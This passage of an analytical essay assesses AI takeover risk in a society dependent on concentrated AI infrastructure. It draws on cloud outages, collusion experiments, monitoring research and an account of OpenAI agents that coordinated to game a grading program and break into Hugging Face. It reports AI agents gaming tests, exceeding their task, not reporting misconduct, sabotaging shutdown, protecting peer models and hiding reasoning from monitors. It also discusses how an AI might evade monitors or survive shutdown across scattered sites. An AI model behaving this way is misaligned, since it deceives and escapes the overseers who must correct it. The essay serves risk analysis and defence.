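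No single data center site has nearly as large a share of AI computing capacity as these companies do. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November 2026 as the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The world's AI chips already needed more than 10,000 megawatts in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the largest site probably has less than a tenth of the total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the large sites it tracks together held about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026.

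Businesses' choice of models is probably more concentrated than the hardware. Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of companies' paid use of language models through APIs. Menlo has a stake in the result as an investor in Anthropic, and the market has changed since, but few people in the industry would dispute that a handful of developers dominate it.

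These developers often don't own the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Anthropic also rents some from SpaceX, whose own models compete with Claude. If a model misbehaves, its developer can withdraw it, and the companies that own the machines can separately switch them off. But a fault at one of those companies can affect several developers.

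### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sends new settings to its customers' computers several times a day so that its software can recognise the latest attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file that triggered a logic error and crashed Windows computers. The company corrected the file 78 minutes later, and no cyberattack was involved, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

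The failure of those computers did so much damage because many of them ran essential services. CrowdStrike had only 15% of its market, but its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The failure hit every airline in the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix (2024), which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated the Fortune 500's direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 American hospitals, detected by monitoring their systems over the internet. Many of the affected services were unrelated to treatment or could not be identified.

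Correcting the file did not revive computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some organisations recovered within hours. Ten days later, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

Macs and Linux machines kept working throughout, as did Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software. A customer's laptop was also unaffected if it was switched off for those 78 minutes. Manufacturers lost only $36 million across 130 companies, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*.

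### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions that are meant to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two automated programs in the Northern Virginia region tried to update the same internet address record. They clashed and left the record empty, so other systems could no longer find DynamoDB, a database many of them relied on. The automation couldn't repair the record, and engineers had to restore it by hand.

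They did so in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The program that manages the region's servers had built up such a backlog that its tasks expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to work one out. The fault had also damaged some of the internal tools they needed for the repair.

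The AWS outage disrupted about 70,000 organisations (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). Parametrix estimated that it cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, about a tenth of what CrowdStrike's update cost the Fortune 500 (Insurance Edge, *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*, 2025). Insurers probably had to cover only about $40 million of the worldwide losses (Insurance Journal, *CyberCube*, 2025).

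Servers already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions were less separate than they looked. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use one common kind of login for Amazon's Redshift data-analysis service, because a defect made it depend on a login system in Virginia.

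In both cases, the company that ran the control point knew how it worked and wanted to repair it. A hostile AI would resist the repair, so these recovery times are closer to a best case. AWS also switched off the faulty automation worldwide until the company could fix it. AWS could do this because it could run the service without the automation for a while, which might not be possible if nobody remembered how.

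### AI outages in 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another. OpenAI reported a routing error that lasted about half an hour, followed by a second period of errors. Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its affected "compute partners". Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours and that no common cause has been publicly confirmed.

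Anthropic may have been one of those partners, since Epoch AI lists it as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. If so, a business that paid for both Claude and Grok in case one failed could have lost both to a fault at a single site.

Claude failed again on 13 November, after trouble at Microsoft that had begun the previous evening. *Küresel çapta kesinti*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, linked the two failures and said that Anthropic had reported problems with checking users' identities and with some connected services. A fault in another company's login system can therefore cut customers off from a model even when its developer runs it on its own servers.

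The longest of these disruptions was in the Middle East, where IncidentHub (2026) mentions trouble at AWS's data centres in early March. A Cisco service for protecting AI applications relied on a cloud provider in the United Arab Emirates and was still down on 12 March, after at least six days (Cisco, *Service outage in UAE region*, 2026).

Even so, large cloud failures have usually stayed local. AWS publishes a report after each of its most serious failures, and a list from July 2026 has 18 reports since 2011. Seventeen of the titles name a single region, though 11 of those 17 are about regions in the eastern United States. Customers who spread their work across regions would have avoided most of the damage.

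### Disabling and commanding

All these failures show that one fault can stop many systems, but not that someone who held the same control point could make those systems do anything useful. CrowdStrike's faulty update stopped check-in desks at several airlines, yet an attacker who sent it could not have rerouted any aircraft.

To command systems through a control point, an AI would need them to accept its instructions as authorised. It would also need people to cooperate, because a payment may require a second person's approval and a lorry may need a driver who agrees to go. And it would need to go unnoticed for long enough to act. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers in 2024, customers knew within minutes that something was wrong. An AI that wanted to use the computers would have to keep them working normally.

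An attacker can reach many organisations through one supplier but take control of only a few. In a 2020 spying operation, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the operation remained secret for around nine months. American officials later said the hackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of the organisations they had reached.

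The hackers kept the number of intrusions small partly to stay hidden and partly because each one took skilled people's time. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would have much less trouble finding the time. But each additional system it used would still make discovery more likely, and it would have to use a great many to take over a society.

The contest model gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of control would help an AI. In the dependent society, one of four rival AI systems with equal access had a threshold of 40 when it acted alone. If it could disable enough services to halve people's resistance, the threshold would fall to 20. If it could direct the other three systems, *a* would rise to 4 and the threshold would fall to 10. Disabling services could also backfire, because people who know they are under attack may work together, and the AI may lose systems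 it needs.

| Control point | What its holder could stop | What its holder could direct |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factories | The supply of new chips | Very little that is already in use |
| Data centre or cloud region | Every service there, unless customers keep copies elsewhere | The machines and connections, but not necessarily the customers' programs |
| Software update channel | Computers that install the update | Whatever the updated program has permission to do, until somebody notices |
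| Widely used AI model | Every service built on the model, until customers switch | The decisions that customers leave to the model |

The model itself is the control point that most directly affects decisions. When a developer updates a model that thousands of companies use to approve invoices or schedule staff, all those companies may start making different decisions on the same day. A misaligned model could influence these decisions without seizing anything, but its copies would have to act together to gain much from them.

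Dependence also makes it easier to command systems at the other layers. An AI that people have put in charge of a cloud region already has the credentials an outside hacker would need to obtain, and its activity is less likely to look suspicious because engineers expect it to change settings all day. An attacker might only be able to cause an outage at a facility run by people, but an AI running the same facility might be able to direct other systems from it. Narrow permissions would limit the damage. An AI that could change internet addresses but not read customers' data could cut off a hospital, but it couldn't alter a prescription.

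### Whether concentration helps the attacker or the defenders

Concentrating AI infrastructure leaves a hostile AI fewer sites to seize, but it also leaves people fewer to guard. Suppose one heavily guarded site runs all of a country's essential AI, and a hostile AI has a 5% chance of seizing it. If people spread the work and the guards over ten sites, each might be easier to seize, with a chance of, say, 20%. If the AI needed at least six of the ten, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, its chance of getting them would be only 0.6%. But if all ten ran the same software and one flaw gave access to every site, its chance would be 20%, four times the chance with a single site.

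The comparison changes if the hostile AI is already running and only has to survive. Suppose each attempt to shut it down at a site has a 5% chance of failing. Running at ten sites instead of one would raise its chance of surviving somewhere from 5% to about 40%, if the attempts are independent. Spreading AI infrastructure across more sites therefore makes it harder for an AI to seize most of the infrastructure but easier for it to hide at one of the sites, as Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" would require.

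Very large data centres are also hard to conceal. Epoch AI finds and measures them using satellite images, building permits and sometimes drones or thermal cameras, and it estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. Sites below about 100 megawatts are much harder to find. If most AI ran in a few dozen enormous buildings, a government could more easily work out where a hostile model could be running, and would know which buildings to shut down by hand. Inspectors still could not tell from a building's size what its computers were doing.

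For now, plenty of computing power lies outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or around 30% of the 20.2 million sold. The rest could run replacements in an emergency if people had suitable models ready and could persuade the chips' owners to interrupt other work. However, Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

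### Open-weight models and national programmes

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. An organisation with its own copy and its own computers can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws it or a cloud region fails, and the developer can't change the copy overnight. This would make the organisation harder to extort by withholding a service, because it would already have a replacement.

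Many organisations run open-weight models on rented computers, though, so a wider choice of models does not always mean relying on more data centres. Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models made up only about 11% of businesses' language-model use in late 2025. Different companies' products may also be adapted from the same open-weight model and share its flaws.

Anyone can examine an open-weight model for signs of hidden aims, which helps defenders. But if someone finds such aims after the model is published, nobody can recall every copy. The owner of a closed model that turned out to be hostile could try to withdraw it, as long as it had not already copied itself elsewhere.

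Governments have also begun to fund their own computing centres. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Together they provide about 0.3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which is far too little to compete in training the most advanced models.

Isambard-AI looks less negligible as a fallback. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion people, which works out at more than 1,000 users for each H100. At that rate, Isambard-AI could serve roughly six million people, or nearly a tenth of Britain's population. This estimate is very rough, and AI agents running a port or hospital all day would need much more computing power than people asking a chatbot a few questions. National centres also buy chips from the same few suppliers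 as everyone else, so they would not protect a country from a long interruption in supply.

On balance, both kinds of dispersal probably raise the capability an AI would need to take over a dependent society. They give people replacements for a hostile system and make it harder to seize most of the infrastructure through one control point. The main drawback is that a hostile AI could survive more easily on scattered hardware, but survival falls far short of takeover, and an AI hiding on a few thousand chips would face defenders with millions. The case for dispersal would be weaker if the published models were themselves misaligned and already capable of great harm.

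Spare models and computers would help in a crisis only if people had prepared them for the work. If a port's AI supplier failed, a national supercomputer could not take over the scheduling unless it had recent copies of the port's data, permission to send instructions to the port's cranes, and staff who had practiced switching over.

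## Whether many AI systems would act together or check one another

A backup AI system helps people only if it stays loyal when the first one acts against them. In the contest model, D is the defence that loyal AI systems supply, and it can make up nine-tenths of the dependent society's total. This single number combines the contributions of many systems, which could fail separately or all at once.

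Suppose a small rogue group with a capability of 10 attacks the dependent society, where people supply 40 units of resistance and ten equal AI systems supply 360. With a = 4 and m = 2, the group has about a 1% chance of success if every defender stays loyal. If five of the ten AI systems changed sides, the two sides would be equally strong. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of changing sides. If their choices are independent, the chance that five or more change sides is about one in 600. If a shared hidden flaw determines whether all ten change sides, the chance is one in ten. Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the risk. If that chance is only 2%, and each system's overall risk stays at 10%, the chance that at least half change sides is still about 2%, or 13 times the figure for independent systems.

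### What joint defection requires

Carlsmith points out that a scenario in which several AIs take power together requires more explanation than one with a single AI. Among other things, there must be a reason why all of the necessary systems are misaligned. This is easiest to explain for copies of the same model, because their motives are highly correlated. He thinks some correlation probably persists between versions of a model with different further training, between successive generations, and between models that different companies train in similar ways. However, even identical copies can behave differently in different circumstances.

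To act together, AIs must be able to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by correctly guessing what the others will do. They must expect to gain from it, even though partners with different aims have to divide what they win. And they must prefer this alliance to the others open to them, including one with a group of people who would end up with a real share of power. Carlsmith compares this with asking why a large group of people doesn't band together to rob a man called Bob. Morality and the law are part of the answer, but the theft would also take organising, each thief's share would be small, and there is no particular reason to pick Bob.

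Accounts of AI takeover often don't explain why AIs would side with one another rather than with people. People could offer to keep an AI running and give it resources if it exposed a conspiracy, so it could get these things without fighting for them. But the AI would have to trust people's promises more than those of its fellow conspirators.

People can also try to prevent coordination directly, for instance by monitoring messages between systems or giving the systems conflicting incentives. Carlsmith suspects this may not work against very powerful AIs that want to coordinate.

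AIs that defect independently don't need an agreement, but they need to defect at around the same time. Christiano suggested that a war or disaster could prompt this, and Carlsmith adds that one AI's attempt could also set off others. The attempt might cause enough disorder to give other AIs an opening, or look likely enough to succeed that they wanted a share. They might also expect their own position to get worse once people had caught the first AI. If a government responded to one rogue model by announcing that it would inspect and retrain all the others within a month, any that were hiding their aims would have only that month to act.

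### Shared errors in different companies' models

Nobody can yet measure directly whether different companies' models share hidden aims, but researchers have measured whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

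*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

Two models can share a false belief about chemistry and still have different goals, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether models would defect together. They are more direct evidence about whether models can check one another, because a monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches will miss some of that system's faults, even if the monitor is loyal. If models keep growing more alike as they improve, buying a second company's model will provide less protection than it does now.

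### Experiments on collusion

Models can coordinate without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The copies could not message each other, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. Carlsmith describes this kind of coordination by anticipation. However, each copy was doing what its instructions asked, and coordinating prices between two firms in a simple market is much easier than coordinating a revolt among thousands of systems.

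*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino et al., 2026) tested whether seven models from several companies would protect another model when doing their assigned job would lead to its shutdown. Some gave false assessments or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect the other model. They did this more for a model that had cooperated with them before. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Protecting another model from shutdown is also a much smaller step than helping it seize power.

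Other researchers have assumed that collusion will happen and looked for ways to defeat it. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 try to slip hidden flaws into computer programs while another copy of GPT-4 reviewed them. The reviewer might deliberately let the other copy's flaws through. To counter this, people can mix in programs they know to be flawed. A colluding reviewer that can't distinguish these from the other copy's work must either report both or be caught missing the planted ones. The method fails if the two copies share a secret signal that people have failed to remove.

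### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI systems acting together against their developer's wishes took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI that may be disloyal. The three spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

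From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on security puzzles. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the puzzles seem to have had no valid solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 puzzles had not been solved by any model. Of the puzzles that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible puzzle worked out that it could leave notes where other agents would see them. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

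The agents were all trying to trick the program that marked the test into passing them. One agent became an organiser and handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up further. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own test but might teach the others something. When one hesitated, another told it that the hesitant agent had already spoiled its own chances and could save hundreds of others.

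On 11 July, one of the agents found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours took part. Agents gained control of parts of the company's systems and copied some private material.

METR concludes that the agents wanted to find out how the marking program worked more than they wanted to steal the answers. AI classifiers sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found an interest in the marking program in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The attack was also pointless, because the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out by cheating. They believed the program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not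 set up such a check.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, while others reported problems to the group instead.

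Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why. Activity fell sharply afterwards, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

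### Copies of one model and models from rival companies

The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model can meet some of Carlsmith's conditions without anyone planning it. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as comparable in scale to OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies had the same bad habits because they had the same training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this led them to improvise other ways to communicate. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common, and training reinforced them.

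The agents' similarity probably helped them communicate too. METR noticed that they understood very short messages that seemed to lack needed context, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model with similar tasks. They still made plenty of mistakes. Some overwrote one another's work, and one gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using digital signatures to prove who they were.

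The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AIs would share power. A trick that fools a marking program can help a thousand agents as easily as one, so the agents had nothing to divide. In a takeover, AIs might have to decide whose aims would prevail. Many of the agents also had little to lose, because they could not solve their puzzle honestly or believed they had already spoiled their result. In Carlsmith's terms, their best non-rogue option was close to worthless. An AI with a secure and useful role would give up more by joining a takeover. Nobody offered the agents a bargain either, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have kept working together if people had made them a good offer.

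The remaining 5% or so of attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models therefore cooperated, but they came from the same company and probably shared much of their training. The percentages don't show whether Sol was less willing to join, because they depend on how many copies of each model were running and how many found the messages.

The July attack did not involve a rival company's model. METR mentions reports that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. If those reports are accurate, several developers have independently produced the same fault, which is the kind of correlation Carlsmith expects between companies that use similar training methods. That would not show that one company's agents would help another's, especially if their developers had given them competing jobs. A much better test would be to put agents from three or four companies in one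 group and give them impossible tasks and a way to exchange messages.

### AI systems as monitors

A weaker AI can sometimes catch a stronger one cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating in the cases they studied when it could read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. Developers can therefore make a monitor ineffective by training a model against what the monitor flags.

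OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it examined. These claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and rarely tried to hide it from people. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, already knowing what had happened, and an AI planning a takeover would have more reason to hide its actions.

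Better detection might not have been enough, because in the contest model a monitor that people ignore adds nothing to D. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier run of the same test. Staff found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. An outage caused by the agents led to a second investigation on 5 July. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, before the managers responsible for such incidents understood how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

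The investigation also relied on AI. METR had six days to study over a thousand very long transcripts, and says it could not have done so without copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Using them cost about $400,000 in computing credits. But the AI analysts made errors that METR's team sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a harmful change as harmless. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they were.

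A second company's model could have checked a sample of the same transcripts. The team could then have read by hand the transcripts on which the two models reached very different conclusions. Agreement would have been less informative, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### How much of the AI would defend people

Suppose loyal and disloyal AI improve at the same rate, and the dependent society's AI systems have a combined strength of 8 per unit of capability. If people's resistance is 40, the takeover threshold is 40 / (8 × (share that attacks − share that defends)).

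| Share of AI that attacks (all values illustrative) | Share that defends people | Share that does nothing | Capability needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 6.25 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 25 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | No even chance at any capability |

A minority of AI systems could win if most of the others did nothing. The agents' failure to warn anyone in July is therefore more worrying than the number that attacked. Refusing to join only kept one agent out of the attack. For D to be large, AI systems have to report misconduct or help stop it, and people have to give them a way to do so that they will think to use.

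D could also be large on an ordinary day and small in a crisis. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. That is encouraging for everyday work, but the agents went wrong when they had impossible tasks, a lot of time and messages from similar agents. A war or disaster of the kind Christiano described could put many systems in similarly unfamiliar conditions at once.

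Experiments could narrow the uncertainty. The estimate of D should rise if models reliably tell people when they discover a rival company's model misbehaving, even if they see no sign of a test and the other model offers them something to keep quiet. It should rise further if staff then stop the offending system within minutes. It should fall if agents from different companies readily join one another's unauthorised projects, or if monitors overlook misconduct by models that resemble them.

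Stronger defenders would also need more access. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff did not respond to an alarm within a short time. That makes sense for a laboratory experiment, which can restart the next day. A similar system for a power grid would need the power to shut down the grid's control software, and a disloyal monitor could misuse that power.

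## Physical means of control under automation

People can also stop an AI without relying on another AI. They can cut the power to a data centre, send soldiers into it, or refuse to repair it. Those who doubt that dependence on AI makes takeover easier count heavily on these physical means of control. But most of these methods require workers, soldiers or technicians, whom automation may replace.

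### Cutting power and network links

Every AI needs electricity. To cut the supply, people need to know which buildings the AI is running in. They also need switches that its software doesn't control, and somebody who knows how to use them. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid often won't be enough, because most have batteries and diesel generators, typically with a day or two of fuel. Some of the newest AI sites, including SpaceXAI's in Memphis, have had their own gas turbines, so people would also have to shut off the gas or go inside.

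Cutting the network links does less damage because the machines and data survive and people can reconnect them quickly. But the AI keeps running inside the building and can still control whatever is there.

More precise tools would make a shutdown less disruptive. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to continue. This should work well unless the agent has compromised the system that issues the credentials. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence could stop an AI even if nobody knew which building it was in. But whoever controlled the licensing system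 could disable every such chip, so an AI that captured it could switch off the systems defending people.

### Why a working switch may go unused

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a model is often an effective safeguard when people know which machines it is running on. In their view, the usual off-switch argument depends on people being able to recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater danger.

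Recognising the danger may be the hardest of these. OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. That should help with hesitation, but it does nothing if no alarm sounds. Axios also reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how much ordinary misconduct the system would miss. But an AI planning a takeover would also choose actions that were hard to detect.

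People may notice an attack without knowing what is behind it. In a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then, the attacker might have been a foreign government, so switching off a data centre would have seemed an odd response.

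An AI may also be running in too many places to shut down easily. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* compares the problem with shutting down Google's web services, which run on millions of servers at dozens of locations. It adds that Google probably wouldn't shut them down even if it could, because they are cheap to run and very profitable. The article also cites computer viruses, which people have struggled to eradicate. That comparison is weaker, because a virus can run on any laptop, while the most capable models need expensive chips. A model might also resist being shut down. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when told to allow them.

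Finally, people may decide that a shutdown would do too much harm. Suppose a takeover would do 100 units of harm, and people think there is a probability q that a suspicious AI is attempting one. If a shutdown would prevent the takeover but do H units of harm itself, they should order it when 100q is greater than H. The probability must be above 2% in a society that depends little on AI, where H is 2, but above 40% in a dependent society where H is 40. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more harm a shutdown would do, the more suspiciously an AI can behave before people should order one. Working manual backups are valuable even if nobody ever uses them, because they lower H and so let people act on weaker evidence.

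Sienicki and Sienicki point out another problem with acting late. Stopping an AI does not undo what people and other systems have already done with its output. If a hostile AI had spent a year designing the software for a country's substations, switching off the AI would leave its designs in place.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considered a much worse situation, in which an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It assessed three possible responses by the United States, acting alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system or remove it.

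Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable. The explosions might wreck the power grids people needed while leaving many of the AI's machines working, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. The internet has so many routes and operators that it probably can't be shut down completely, and even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services. The specialised programs are still speculative and might get out of control themselves. He therefore urged governments to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent an AI from spreading in this way.

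Physical levers may still be useful despite his findings. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which he notes would probably be better whenever people could identify specific targets. In a society dependent on AI, people would have installed most of it themselves, so they would at least know where they had put it, although those places might include every port, hospital and power station.

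### Occupying sites and holding supplies

Soldiers or police who occupy a data centre can turn it off, or they can bring in technicians to isolate the suspect machines and keep the others working, which makes occupation less disruptive than a blackout. Occupying 100 major sites with 500 people each would take 50,000 people, fewer than serve in the British Army.

Automation may make it harder to find technicians who understand a site. If only the AI understands how the site works, people who occupy it will have to ask the AI which machines they can safely unplug. Near-complete automation would also leave fewer human soldiers to send, and those soldiers might face automated guards.

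Control of land, food and fuel lets people survive a shutdown for longer, though it doesn't stop an AI. Finland, for example, keeps at least six months' worth of grain in its emergency reserves. Stored grain is useful however much of the economy AI runs, provided that people can reach it and move it.

Possessing a machine is a less reliable means of control. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya. According to CNN, they then found that somebody had disabled the machines remotely. Farmers who depend on AI-managed equipment could find their own tractors disabled in the same way. To keep working, they would need older machines or a way to run the new ones without the manufacturer's software.

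### Strikes

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. The real government fled, and the unions called a general strike. Trains stopped running, and much of the city lost water, gas and electricity. Many civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, unable to run the capital even though his troops controlled it.

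Strikes often fail when employers can replace the strikers. About 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike kept most flights running. An AI that could already do the strikers' jobs would make them much easier to replace.

Partial automation can leave some workers with strong leverage. If software does most of the work at a port, the few technicians who maintain the cranes may be able to stop the whole port. Workers can also use their leverage to slow its loss. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, and their final contract limited automation. Under near-complete automation, a strike would stop little. In a society dependent on AI, strikers who stopped an AI's work would also cut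 off their own food and electricity.

### Why soldiers refuse

An AI would need human soldiers to rule by force today, and people would need soldiers to stop it. Research on coups suggests that soldiers' actions depend heavily on what they expect other soldiers to do.

Singh's *Seizing Power* examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. It explains coups as coordination games, in which officers mainly want to end up on the same side as one another. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, this is because soldiers on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore do best when they persuade the rest of the army that they have already won, which is one reason they often head for the broadcasting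 station.

A convincing message can also defeat a coup. On 23 February 1981, armed Civil Guards took the Spanish parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Early the next morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and condemned the coup. Any commander still wavering now knew which side the others were likely to take, and the hostage-takers had surrendered by midday.

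A human army is a less certain safeguard against AI than it might seem, because an AI that ran the army's communications could tell each unit that all the others had accepted its orders. Soldiers who would have resisted as a group might then obey because they thought no one else was resisting. Officers could guard against this by arranging to meet in person or by keeping simple radios outside the AI's network, but they would have to do so before the crisis.

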